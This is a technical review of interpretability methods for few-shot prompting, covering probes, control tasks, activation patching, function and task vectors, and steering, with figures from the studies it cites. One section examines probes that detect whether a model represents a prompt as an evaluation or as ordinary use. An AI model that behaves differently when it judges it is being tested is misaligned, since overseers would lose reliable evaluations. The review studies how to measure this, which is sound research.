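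Random text differs from demonstrations in more than content. As Ovcharov acknowledges, it also has different token frequencies and no normal syntax. The content delta therefore includes the effects of ordinary language, subject matter and label words, along with any effect of the relation between texts and labels. He suggests shuffled demonstrations and wrong labels as finer controls. For the antonym prompt, a series of controls could look like this:

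| Demonstrations | What they share with the real ones |
|---|---|
| random tokens | length and layout |
| "table → green", "run → seven" | length, layout and ordinary words |
| "hot → small", "big → cold" | length, layout and the exact words |
| "hot → cold", "big → small" | (the real demonstrations) |

Only comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of pairing inputs with labels. A small difference between them would not show that the model failed to recognize the task, because it can do so without the pairing.

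Subtracting one cosine distance from another is also a doubtful way to isolate an effect, because it ignores the direction of each shift. Suppose random text turns the hidden state 20 degrees one way and demonstrations turn it 20 degrees the other way. Both shifts have a cosine distance of 0.06, so the content delta is zero, but the two states are 40 degrees apart. In Llama 3.3 70B, shifts of 0.319 and 0.252 correspond to angles of roughly 47 and 42 degrees, so the angle between the few-shot and random-text states could be from about 5 to 89 degrees. Calculating 1 − cos(h_random, h_few-shot) would measure the difference directly and needs no extra runs of the model.

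Ovcharov also blocked the last token in Llama 3.3 70B from attending to the demonstrations. Accuracy on news rose from 55.9% to 59.3%, compared with 58.3% without demonstrations. He takes this as confirmation that the demonstrations were doing harm. These percentages correspond to 114, 121 and 119 correct answers, respectively.

A net gain of seven is good evidence only if hardly any answers went from right to wrong. If nine became right and two became wrong, an exact test gives p = 0.065. The block was also incomplete, because the query's tokens could still attend to the demonstrations and the last token could attend to the query. He also ran this model with its weights compressed to 4 bits, which he says may have caused the problem.

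In a separate study, *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026), a larger shift did not mean a larger benefit. Models wrote programs from a description, with or without software tests in the prompt. Adding one, two and three tests to the description gave average shifts of 0.0234, 0.0262 and 0.0289. Three tests with no description gave a larger shift, 0.0428, but removing the description made the programs correct less often.

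Researchers should check that a control prompt actually removes what it is meant to remove. One of the same study's earlier control conditions was supposed to shuffle the tests, but in 160 of the 378 tasks in one dataset, the shuffled prompt still contained exactly the same set of tests.

### From a shift to a change in the answer

A shift affects behaviour only if it changes the probability of an answer. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, connect the two with a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curved function near a point by a straight line. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states under two prompts with the same meaning, let Δh be h₁ − h₀, and let p be the probability of a given next token, usually the right answer. Then:

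```
log p(h₁) − log p(h₀)  ≈  g · Δh
|g · Δh|  ≤  |g| × |Δh|
```

Here g is the gradient at h₀, a vector that describes how steeply log p changes with each number in the hidden state. The second line is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the change to the length of the gradient times the length of the shift.

The limit is often far above the actual change. If g = (2, 0), a move of (0.3, 0) raises the log probability by 0.6, which multiplies the probability by about 1.8. A move of (0, 0.3) is equally long but has no effect, because the slope in that direction is zero. A representation shift measures only the size of the move, but whether the answer changes also depends on its direction.

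Liu and Chu tested 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in 12 templates, without demonstrations. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between hidden states grew from close to 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late layers. The gradient shrank, but its product with the distance still rose. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push prompts with the same meaning apart, whereas an image classifier they trained drew images of the same class together.

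This contrast partly comes from how they measured distance. They scaled the image features to length 1 before comparing them, so the largest possible distance was 2. They evidently did not scale the hidden states, since some were 70 apart. Hidden states usually get longer from layer to layer as the components add to them, so the distance between two of them can grow while the angle stays the same. A distance of 70 may also be too large for a straight-line approximation, and the upper limit would then no longer hold.

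In their comparison of different kinds of edit, typing errors usually moved the hidden state further than changes to spacing and punctuation, which moved it further than paraphrases. Typing errors break words into different tokens, while a paraphrase keeps most of the tokens. A misspelling that a reader would hardly notice can therefore cause a big shift.

Liu and Chu also found that, in all but two of the models, the template explained more of the variation in the next token's score than the question did. Some of that variation is probably legitimate. Four of their templates end with "Answer:", but five end after the last option, where the most likely continuation may be a line break, so a lower score for the letter there doesn't mean the model misread the question.

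### Training a probe

Shift compares two states without naming the property that differs between them. A probe looks for a named property. To train one for the antonym task, a researcher would:

1. write several hundred few-shot prompts, half with antonym demonstrations and half with translations;
2. run the model on each prompt and record the same activation every time, such as the hidden state at the final arrow after layer 15;
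3. fit a classifier to most of these vectors, with the task as the label;
4. test the classifier on the remaining vectors.

The usual classifier is linear. It calculates w · h + b, where h is the activation, and predicts "antonyms" if the result is positive. Training sets the vector w and the number b but doesn't change the language model. Some researchers skip the fitting and use the difference between the two groups' average activations as w. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) uses a version of this for few-shot prompts with eight tasks. It averages the activations for each task and assigns a new prompt to the task with the nearest average.

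Researchers often report probe results as an AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random example of one class higher than a random example of the other. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

A probe that does well on new prompts may be detecting the task, or only a word or separator that tends to occur with it. A powerful enough probe can also learn to work out most of the answer itself from very basic information, such as the current word.

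### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for how much a probe can memorise. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or adjective, from ELMo, a language model that predates the dominance of transformers. Their control task used the same sentences and the same 45 tags, but gave each distinct word a random tag that it kept wherever it appeared. Grammar is no help in predicting such tags, so the probe has to identify the word and memorise its tag. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

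```
selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task
```

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes predicted parts of speech about equally well, but the large network could learn the random tags almost as well as the real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore poor evidence that ELMo represents grammar in an accessible form. Dropout, the most common way to constrain such probes, did not reliably help.

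Hewitt and Liang also ran a linear probe on an untrained network that received ELMo's basic word vectors, and it reached 96.3%. So a probe can score in the high nineties on a network that has learned nothing about context. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe on the first layer relied more on the identity of each word.

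A probe with low selectivity can still be a good probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that scored 74.5% on the part-of-speech control task, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random labels keep the representation from helping with the control task. A representation that makes words easy to identify will help any probe look up their random tags.

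A more serious limitation for few-shot research is that a standard control task does not detect a confounded feature. Suppose that every antonym prompt uses arrows and every translation prompt uses "Q:" and "A:". A linear probe that uses only the separator would distinguish the two tasks with 100% accuracy. On a control task that gives each query word a random label, the separator would be useless and the probe might score near 50%. The probe would therefore have high selectivity even though it had not detected the relation.

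Control labels can instead be based on the feature that the probe is suspected of using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such controls for probes that predict whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will restore the right answer when copied into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves only the relation between position and success.

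All 50 probes at the main layers beat the second control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone does not explain their success. For few-shot tasks, a researcher could control for the template instead of position by shuffling the task labels within each template.

### When the format gives away the label

A probe can reach perfect accuracy by detecting a task's format. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, probed Qwen3-14B on three benchmarks that represent deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. A linear probe told the benchmarks apart with 100% accuracy, but accuracy fell to chance after the researchers statistically removed the effects of source, number of answer options and response length.

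Sahoo and colleagues conclude that format accounts for the whole separation. However, each type of reasoning came from only one benchmark, so removing information about the benchmark also removes information about the type of reasoning. Accuracy would fall to chance even if the model represented the three types perfectly, so these three benchmarks cannot settle whether format explains the whole separation. Settling that would require several benchmarks for each type of reasoning, in overlapping formats.

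Conflict items can expose a confounded probe more directly. *False Sense of Security* (2025) takes probes meant to detect harmful requests and tests them on harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these as harmful. Probes on the first, middle and last layers all lost much of their accuracy on unfamiliar data, so moving to another layer did not solve this wider problem.

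Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used conflict items for both testing and training. Earlier researchers had trained probes to detect whether a model represents a prompt as a test or as ordinary use. They typically compared benchmark questions with messages from users, so the context and the format changed together. Devbunova separated them with four sets of prompts for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

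- benchmark questions in their usual format;
- opening lines from MuTual, a dataset for testing dialogue models, as casual evaluation prompts;
- real users' messages to a chatbot;
- the same kind of user messages, which another model had rewritten as benchmark questions.

The standard probe trained on the first and third sets, which Devbunova matched for length. In those sets, "is this a test?" and "does this look like a benchmark?" have the same answer. The other probe trained on all four, an approach called decorrelated training because the format no longer predicts the label. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation:

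| Prompts | Intended label | Standard training | Decorrelated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | evaluation | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Casual evaluation prompts | evaluation | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User messages | ordinary use | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User messages in benchmark format | ordinary use | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe's predictions matched the format in both sets where format and context conflict. Rewriting user messages in an academic tone, without a benchmark layout, had almost no effect, so formality was not the cue. The rewriting had left answers in some prompts. After Devbunova removed those answers, the share of rewritten messages that the probe classified as evaluation rose from 55–70% to 94–95%.

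The labels are less reliable than the table suggests. They are meant to record each prompt's origin, which the model may be unable to infer. A user's question with four lettered options added looks like a test, and a person might well call it one. The opening line of a MuTual dialogue may contain no sign of evaluation. Devbunova acknowledges that some of the sets are only proxies.

It is also unclear what the second probe learned. Its test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts, so it could succeed by recognising the sources. Devbunova ran both probes on 920 prompts from two sets of safety tests, AdvBench and HarmBench. Both probes classified all 920 prompts as ordinary use, although they came from evaluations. Decorrelated training removed the dependence on one known format, but the probe failed on evaluation prompts from new sources.

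### A different direction for each wording

Researchers also choose the wording of the prompts they use to build a probe. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six ways to tell a model that it is being evaluated and six to tell it that it is in ordinary use. Pairing each of the first six with each of the second gave 36 pairs, all placed around the same task text. For each pair, subtracting the average activation under one wording from the average under the other gives a direction for evaluation awareness.

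To score a direction, Noël measured how well it separated 400 other prompts, half of a dispute in the field being whether larger models score higher. The score is the largest distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at any layer. Two earlier studies had reported trends with model size in opposite directions. These are the scores of four Qwen2.5 models for one evaluation wording and three wordings for ordinary use:

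| Wording for ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A production service handling requests | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Across all 36 pairs, the correlations ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative, so a researcher who tried only one wording could have reported either a positive or a negative trend.

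The correlation of −0.82 comes from only four models and depends entirely on the smallest, since the other three have nearly equal scores. But the trends are not just noise from the choice of test prompts. When Noël split those prompts into random halves, the slopes from the two halves had a correlation of 0.78. Two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, also showed both positive and negative correlations.

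The directions differed too. Two directions from the same wording, built on separate halves of the task texts, had a cosine of 0.9995, while two from different wordings had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. More task texts would therefore make a direction more repeatable without making it less dependent on its wording. Noël also found that differences between the four models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. A broader set of models would probably differ more, and in a separate analysis of seven models the share was 4.6%.

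The directions should differ somewhat between wordings, because an agent in the middle of a job and a person having a private chat are different situations. Still, 27% of the variation in direction was shared by all the wordings. An average over many wordings might capture this shared part better than any single one.

The test prompts add another confound because one class consists of synthetic multiple-choice questions and the other of real user requests. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël therefore adapted the control task to directions. He took the pairs of prompts from one of the earlier studies and randomly reversed the sign of each pair's difference before averaging, which removes any consistent information about evaluation. The resulting directions still reached 70% to 116% of that study's published scores. Even a score well above zero,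 such as 0.2, is unimpressive if a direction with no consistent meaning scores as high.

### Probing for few-shot tasks

The probe studies on evaluation awareness, harmful requests and types of reasoning are about prompts in general, not few-shot tasks. They show how a probe can fail, but not how often few-shot probes fail in these ways.

One task in *Single-Position Intervention Fails* turns "cat" into "CAT", another turns "5" into "10", and a third turns "happy" into "positive". A probe could tell these tasks apart by their capital letters, digits and small set of label words, without representing any of the relations. Antonyms and synonyms would be harder to tell apart this way, especially if both sets of demonstrations used the same words.

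Some probes work on wordings they were not trained on. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe for the directive in a prompt was trained on four wordings and tested on a fifth. At two of the deeper layers, the AUROC was at least 0.974 whichever of the five was left out. Accuracy did fall somewhat on templates the probe had not seen. Noël built each direction from a single pair of wordings, so training on several may partly explain the better result.

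The same test suits few-shot tasks. A researcher would present every task in every template, train the probe on all templates but one, and test it on the held-out template. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) lists three easy comparisons to run alongside a probe: a classifier given only the prompt's length, a classifier given only its vocabulary, and a probe with random labels. If the probe can distinguish antonym prompts from synonym prompts in the held-out template, and the length and vocabulary classifiers cannot, then those surface features are unlikely to explain the probe's accuracy.

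## What changing activations shows about cause

A probe can detect information about the task in a hidden state even if the model never uses that information. To test whether the model uses it, a researcher has to change the activation during a run and see whether the answer changes. The most common method is activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the matching activation from another.

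### Patching one attention head

On the antonym prompt, patching takes three runs:

1. **Clean run.** Give the model "hot → cold", "big → small" and "clean →". Record each attention head's output at the final arrow, and the probability of "dirty".
2. **Shuffled run.** Swap the labels, to give "hot → small" and "big → cold", and record the probability of "dirty" again.
3. **Patched run.** Repeat the shuffled run, but replace one head's output at the final arrow with its output from the clean run. The later layers then work from the changed sum.

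With invented probabilities, the results might be:

| Run | Probability of "dirty" |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.60 |
| Shuffled | 0.20 |
| Shuffled, with head A from the clean run | 0.32 |
| Shuffled, with head B from the clean run | 0.20 |

Transplanting head A's output restores 0.12 of the 0.40 that shuffling removed, and transplanting head B's output restores none. The last three runs use the same text, so the difference must come from the transplanted output.

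Todd and colleagues call this difference the causal indirect effect (CIE). They transplant a head's average output over many clean prompts for the task, instead of its output from a single prompt:

```
CIE(head, p̃) = P(correct answer | p̃, head output := ā) − P(correct answer | p̃)
AIE(head)    = average of CIE over all tasks and their shuffled prompts p̃
```

Here p̃ is a shuffled prompt and ā is the average clean output. Averaging reduces the influence of each prompt's particular words and keeps what the prompts have in common. The second quantity, the average indirect effect (AIE), is used to rank the heads.

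The AIE is an average over tasks, so it tends to be higher for heads that help with many of them. A head that adds 0.30 on antonyms and nothing on five other tasks has an AIE of 0.05, the same as a head that adds 0.05 on all six. Someone studying how the model represents opposite meanings would probably care more about the first head.

The choice of shuffled prompt also matters, because patching can only detect what differs between the two runs. GPT-J got 39.1% of answers right with shuffled labels, averaged over six tasks, but only 5.5% with no demonstrations. So the shuffled prompts still contain a lot of information about the task, for example in their vocabulary. A head that supplies this information equally well in both runs will have a CIE near zero, even if the model relies on it.

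### Function vectors

To build a function vector for GPT-J, Todd and colleagues took the 10 heads with the highest AIE out of 448. These heads are mostly in the early and middle layers, and they attend mainly to the labels in the demonstrations. The function vector for a task t is the sum of their average outputs on that task:

```
v_t = Σ ā_t(head)     over the chosen heads
h   ← h + v_t         at the last token, after a chosen layer
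```

To inject the vector, the researchers gave the model a prompt without demonstrations, such as "clean →", and added the vector to the hidden state at the final token. In GPT-J, they did this after layer 9, about a third of the way through the model. The vectors for all tasks come from the same attention heads, so the antonym and translation vectors differ only in those heads' average outputs.

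The table gives average accuracy on the six tasks, as a percentage. It includes only queries that the model answered correctly with ten demonstrations, so 100% would mean a full recovery.

| Model | No demonstrations | With vector | Shuffled labels | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

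Choosing the heads made a large difference. When Todd and colleagues added the whole average hidden state to GPT-J instead, accuracy without demonstrations rose only to 9.5%.

The vector cannot simply contain the answer, because one antonym vector works for many queries with different antonyms. It also stops working when added in late layers, which suggests later layers have to process it.

### Task vectors

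Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used a simpler method that takes the whole hidden state and does not select heads:

1. Give the model the demonstrations and a dummy query, such as "plum →", and record the hidden state at the final arrow after layer L. This is the task vector θ.
2. Give the model only "clean →", and overwrite the hidden state at the arrow after layer L with θ.
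3. Let the remaining layers run. They can still attend to "clean" at its own position, so they have access to both the task vector and the real query.

The dummy query keeps information about the real query out of θ. Hendel and colleagues chose the layer L by trying different layers on a separate set of queries. They tested 18 tasks on seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The method kept about 80% to 90% of ordinary few-shot accuracy, while the same models reached only 10% to 20% without demonstrations or the vector.

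They take this as evidence that a model compresses the demonstrations into a rule and then applies the rule to the query. But in an ordinary few-shot prompt, the later layers could also look back at the demonstrations and bypass any such rule. To check, Hendel and colleagues put demonstrations of one task in the prompt and injected the vector for another:

| Demonstrations | Injected vector | Accuracy on the injected task |
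|---|---|---|
| present to past tense | present tense to gerund | 95% |
| last item of a list | first item of a list | 78% |
| next letter | capital letter | 77% |

Without the injection, the model did the demonstrated task correctly at least 92% of the time. The vector therefore usually overrode the demonstrations, although three pairs of tasks are a small sample.

### A failure at other positions

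*Single-Position Intervention Fails* seems to contradict these results. It tested Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on eight tasks, with five demonstrations per prompt. From layer 4 onwards, probes on the last token of the demonstrations identified the task with 100% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Replacing the activation at that token with an average from another task did not make the model switch tasks at any of the 28 layers. Setting the activation to zero at layer 14 did not hurt performance, so the model did not need it.

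Replacing many activations at once did work. These are the results at layer 8 for the most successful of the pairs tested at length, with 50 queries per condition:

| Demonstration tokens replaced | Switched to the other task |
|---|---|
| all | 96% |
| labels only | 94% |
| inputs only | 0% |

The 96% success rate has a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. The activations came from prompts for putting a word in capitals and were transplanted into prompts for repeating a word, so success meant that "cat" produced "CAT" instead of "cat cat". The paper reports an average success rate of 16.7% over all 56 ordered pairs of tasks, but the results in its table average 12.3%.

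Some of these pairs could hardly have succeeded, because the transplant leaves the receiving prompt's query unchanged, and the transplanted task may not apply to that query. Activations from the number-doubling task never transferred, but the receiving prompts always ended with a word or a pattern of letters, such as "apple", which can't be doubled like a number. Activations from the capitals task scored 100% in the doubling prompts, but the capital form of "5" is "5", so a model that just copied the query would also score 100%. Four of the tasks (capitals, first letter, repetition and counting letters) make sense for any word, and the 12 ordered pairs among them average 35%.

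### Whether the receiving prompts explain the conflict

Hendel and colleagues mostly injected their vectors into prompts without demonstrations, where nothing opposes the new task. Todd and colleagues used such prompts too, or prompts with shuffled labels. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, the receiving prompt had five correct demonstrations of a different task. That would be a natural explanation for the failure, but the studies also changed different tokens:

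| Token changed | Receiving prompt has no demonstrations | Receiving prompt demonstrates another task |
|---|---|---|
| the last one before the answer | 80–90% of few-shot accuracy (Hendel and colleagues) | 77–95% accuracy on the injected task (Hendel and colleagues) |
| a single earlier one | mostly poor recovery (Li and colleagues) | 0% (*Single-Position Intervention Fails*) |

Position explains the conflict better than the receiving prompt does, because it makes a large difference in both columns, while the receiving prompt makes little difference in either row. However, these studies used different models and tasks. A direct test would patch the final token of Llama 3.2 3B on the same eight tasks.

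Another explanation in the paper is that function vectors work because averaging over many prompts captures information spread across tokens. But Hendel and colleagues took each vector from a single prompt, and the failed transplants were themselves averages over ten prompts.

The model computes its prediction from the final token's hidden state, so an activation at an earlier token matters only if later tokens attend to it, and those tokens can also attend to the four other demonstrations. This also explains why the transplant needed nearly every label. Replacing 10 of about 19 label tokens gave 10% transfer, and replacing all of them gave 90%. The encoding seems more likely to be redundant than not, since the remaining labels were enough to keep the model doing the original task, although the paper concludes that it has little redundancy.

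Adding random noise to the activations at the first query token in the early layers cut accuracy by between 53% and 100%. The paper presents this as evidence that the query position is necessary for the task. But noise there also damages the word the model has to transform, so accuracy would fall even if the task information were intact.

A model could hold information at the labels early on and summarise it later at the final token. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) describes this two-stage process in Gemma-2 2B. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the summary is a linear combination of the demonstrations. Replacing all the labels would change the inputs to such a summary, and replacing the final hidden state would change the summary itself.

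### Whether an output format is what transfers

*Single-Position Intervention Fails* also claims that the transplanted activations encode an output template, such as "one word" or "word, separator, word", and not the task. Its best evidence comes from pairs of tasks that share an operation but differ in answer format. Transfer was 0% between counting letters with the answer "5" and counting them with the answer "five". It was also 0% between two versions of a capitalisation task, one of which put a full stop after the capitalised word. If the activations encoded only the operation, neither difference in format should have affected transfer.

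Other results in the paper don't fit:

- Activations from the letter-counting task transferred to capitals prompts 100% of the time, although a digit and a capitalised word look less alike than "5" and "five".
- Transfer between sentiment prompts with the labels "positive" and "negative" and prompts with "good" and "bad" was 95% to 100%. The paper takes this to mean that the template is separate from the label words. But it counts a transfer only when the answer is correct for the source task, so the model must have switched to the source's label words. That suggests the label words transferred too.
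- Repeating a word transferred perfectly to a task that repeats it N times when N was 2, and not at all when N was 3 or 4. The paper calls this strong evidence for matching token counts. When N is 2, both tasks have the same correct answer, "cat cat", so the model would score 100% even if the transplant did nothing.
- One part of the paper says that matching token counts drive transfer, and another says that tokenization does not explain it.

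The full-stop result may come from the method. An extra token in each demonstration shifts everything after it, and the transplant copies activations position by position, so some would land in the wrong place. This misalignment is less likely for "5" and "five", which are probably one token each. But those comparisons used only ten queries, and 0 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 28%.

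A deeper difficulty is that several of the tasks consist of a change in format. When the task is to put words in capitals, for example, the operation also determines how the answer looks. Averaging over ten prompts with different words leaves mostly the information that the labels are capitalised words, and transplanting that information cannot distinguish a template from a rule. Antonyms and synonyms would make a better test because their answers look alike. The study includes antonyms, but no other task whose answers are ordinary lower-case words from an open vocabulary.

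### Information that does not transfer

Li and colleagues found that a classifier can identify the task from tokens throughout a prompt, but usually only the last token before an answer transfers the task to a new prompt. They searched for the best layer for each kind of token, so a poor choice of layer does not explain why the other tokens failed.

Transferable information also improves with more demonstrations. Li and colleagues took vectors from prompts with up to 32 demonstrations, and the vectors taken after more demonstrations restored more accuracy. Few-shot accuracy rose at a similar rate, so the share that a vector recovered stayed fairly steady. This was true of 12 of their 14 simple tasks.

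In the other two tasks, the model had to count how many of three words were colours or fruits. It got better at this with more demonstrations, but even with 32, the vector recovered less than half of the model's few-shot accuracy. All three sizes of Gemma 3 showed this pattern, and the same tasks were hard to transfer in Qwen3. Li and colleagues suggest that counting needs a running total, which a vector from one token either does not capture or cannot restart. A researcher who relied on patching alone might conclude that the model had not learned to count.

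### Heads for the labels and heads for the mapping

A vector that restores accuracy may do so by supplying the set of possible answers, the mapping from inputs to answers, or both. Yang and colleagues try to attribute these two functions to different attention heads, which they call task recognition heads and task learning heads.

Their scores use a head's output at the last token, a, and a label's row in the unembedding matrix, u. The label space is the span of these label vectors.

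```
recognition score = length of the part of a that lies in the label space
learning score    = average of a · (u_correct − u_wrong) over the wrong labels
                    ÷ recognition score
```

Suppose that "positive" is (1, 0, 0) and "negative" is (0, 1, 0), and that "positive" is correct. Three invented heads would score:

| Head output | Recognition | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 2) | 4.24 | 0 |
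| (3, 1, 2) | 3.16 | 0.63 |
| (0.03, 0.01, 2) | 0.03 | 0.63 |

The first head makes both labels more likely than other words but does not help choose between them. The second makes both labels more likely and also favours the correct one. The third has the same learning score as the second, but its contribution is a hundred times smaller. A high learning score therefore shows the direction of a head's contribution but not its importance. Measuring importance requires an intervention. Yang and colleagues intervene by switching heads off and by using their outputs to steer the model. They report that the two groups of heads affect recognition and learning separately.

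They also compared both groups with induction heads. An induction head finds earlier occurrences of the current token and copies what came next, so at a final colon it tends to copy earlier labels. In Llama 3 8B, the top 10% of induction heads ranked on average around the top 20% for recognition, but only around the top 50% for learning, which is about what unrelated rankings would give. So induction heads seem to help mainly by narrowing the answer to the demonstrated labels, which fits the behavioural results of Long and colleagues.

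The recognition score depends on how the answers are written. Yang and colleagues argue that the label space also covers related words, such as "favourable" for "positive". A label space containing "cold" is unlikely to extend to the letter d, so a head could score high on open-ended antonyms and low on the multiple-choice version.

### Tasks with several steps

Most function and task vector experiments use tasks with a one-word answer. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026) built a dataset of 3,096 more varied tasks, such as rewriting a sentence as a command or labelling its parts of speech. They took a task vector from six demonstrations and a dummy query, injected it into Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, and had another language model score the output from 0 to 10 for format and for correctness.

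Single vectors did well on one-step tasks. With the vector for a topic classification task, Llama labelled "World Cup football results" as "Sports", whereas without it the model began a list. But on the parts-of-speech task, the model repeated the sentence when given the vector, although it labelled the words when given the demonstrations. Llama's average correctness score was below 3 out of 10 even at the best layer.

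Format scores were consistently higher than correctness scores. This could happen if a vector encoded the kind of answer required but not the full mapping. But the format is also often easier to get right, so the gap alone is not enough to determine what the vector contains.

Tikhonov and colleagues then studied a task with obvious parts, turning a description of a car into a structured record of its colour, city and model. At each step of writing the record, they replaced Llama's current hidden state with the one from each position in the last demonstration's record in turn. In their example, the model could not predict which field came after the colour without a replacement. Only the hidden state from the comma before "city" made it write "city", and only the one from the next comma made it write "model". But the hidden states from any of the three field names could make it write the colon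 and quotation marks that follow a name.

This supports the view that a complex task needs several vectors, one for each part. But a hidden state from the comma before "city" may contain little more than a prediction that the next word is "city". One could test this by using a demonstration with different field names, such as "town" instead of "city", and checking which name the model writes.

### Adding demonstrations and adding a vector

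Adding a vector and adding demonstrations can have the same effect on an answer. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe both as ways of changing how strongly a model favours one concept over its alternative. In their account, demonstrations are evidence, and a vector changes the prior, meaning how likely the concept was before any evidence. Their equation is:

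```
log( p / (1 − p) ) = b + γ N^(1−α) + a m
```

Here p is the probability of the answer that fits the concept, N is the number of demonstrations, and m is the strength of the vector. The other letters are constants fitted to the model's behaviour. Demonstrations have diminishing returns when α is between 0 and 1. With the invented values b = −4, γ = 1, α = 0.5 and a = 2, the equation gives:

| Demonstrations | p without the vector | p with the vector (m = 1) |
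|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

In this example, the model reaches a probability of 0.50 with 16 demonstrations, or with only 4 if the vector is added, so the vector replaces 12 demonstrations. The vector always adds 2 to the log odds, but it adds 0.10 to the probability in the first row and 0.38 in the other two. Because indirect effects are differences in probability, the same head could have a larger CIE under one template than under another merely because the model started closer to 50%.

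Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation mainly on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say things that fit a persona. "Yes" fitted the persona for half the statements, so a vector that only favoured "yes" would not have worked. Across five personas, the equation's predicted probabilities correlated at 0.98 with the actual ones at vector strengths not used to fit it. The pattern was similar on a sentiment task with rearranged labels, which is closer to an ordinary few-shot task.

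The close fit is good evidence that the two effects add up in log odds. It is weaker evidence that the model has anything like a prior, because any mechanism that adds a constant to the log odds would produce the same curves. The equation describes averages over many questions. Very strong vectors did not fit the pattern, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

Bigelow and colleagues found that vectors from prompts with several demonstrations had less effect than vectors from a single query when all the vectors were scaled to the same length. Li and colleagues found that more demonstrations gave better vectors, but they replaced the hidden state instead of adding to it and did not equalise the vectors' lengths, which may explain the different results.

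### How often steering works

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested how well vectors work outside the few models in the original studies. They covered up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 11 tasks that included antonyms, capital cities and translation. The table shows what percentage of combinations of model and task reached a given share of the accuracy with five demonstrations:

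| Method | 50% of few-shot accuracy | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vector, best settings | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vector, best layer | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

So even with the best settings, function vectors failed to recover half of few-shot accuracy in about a quarter of the combinations. These figures also somewhat overstate how well function vectors work, because Da Silva and colleagues tried eight numbers of heads, eight strengths and every layer, which is up to 2,048 settings for a 32-layer model, and reported the best result on 50 test words. The inflation is probably small on tasks where a wrong setting rarely produces the right word by accident.

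The settings that worked varied a lot. On capital cities, the function vector for Mistral 7B v0.3 had little effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half the heads in the model. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a handful of heads carry the task. Instruction tuning and similar further training made function vectors work better on average and task vectors work worse. Da Silva and colleagues found no architectural feature that explained the differences, apart from unusual behaviour in Gemma 2 9B.

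A failed injection is weak evidence that a model has no internal representation of the task, because the vector may be too weak, come from the wrong heads or go into the wrong layer. A success in one model is also weak evidence about other models, even related ones.

### An effect through an unused route

Even when patching changes the answer, the explanation can still be wrong. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, identified one way this can happen when researchers patch only part of an activation, such as its component along one direction. The patch can activate what they call a dormant parallel pathway, which makes the model behave as if a feature had changed.

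A small invented example shows how. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for antonym prompts and −1 for translation prompts, but the rest of the model ignores it. The second affects the answer, but it is always 0 in ordinary use. A researcher patches the component along the diagonal direction, (1, 1), from an antonym run into a translation run:

| What the researcher patches | Activation afterwards | Effect on the answer |
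|---|---|---|
| nothing | (−1, 0) | none |
| the first number | (1, 0) | none, because the model ignores it |
| the second number | (−1, 0) | none, because it is 0 in both runs |
| the whole activation | (1, 0) | none |
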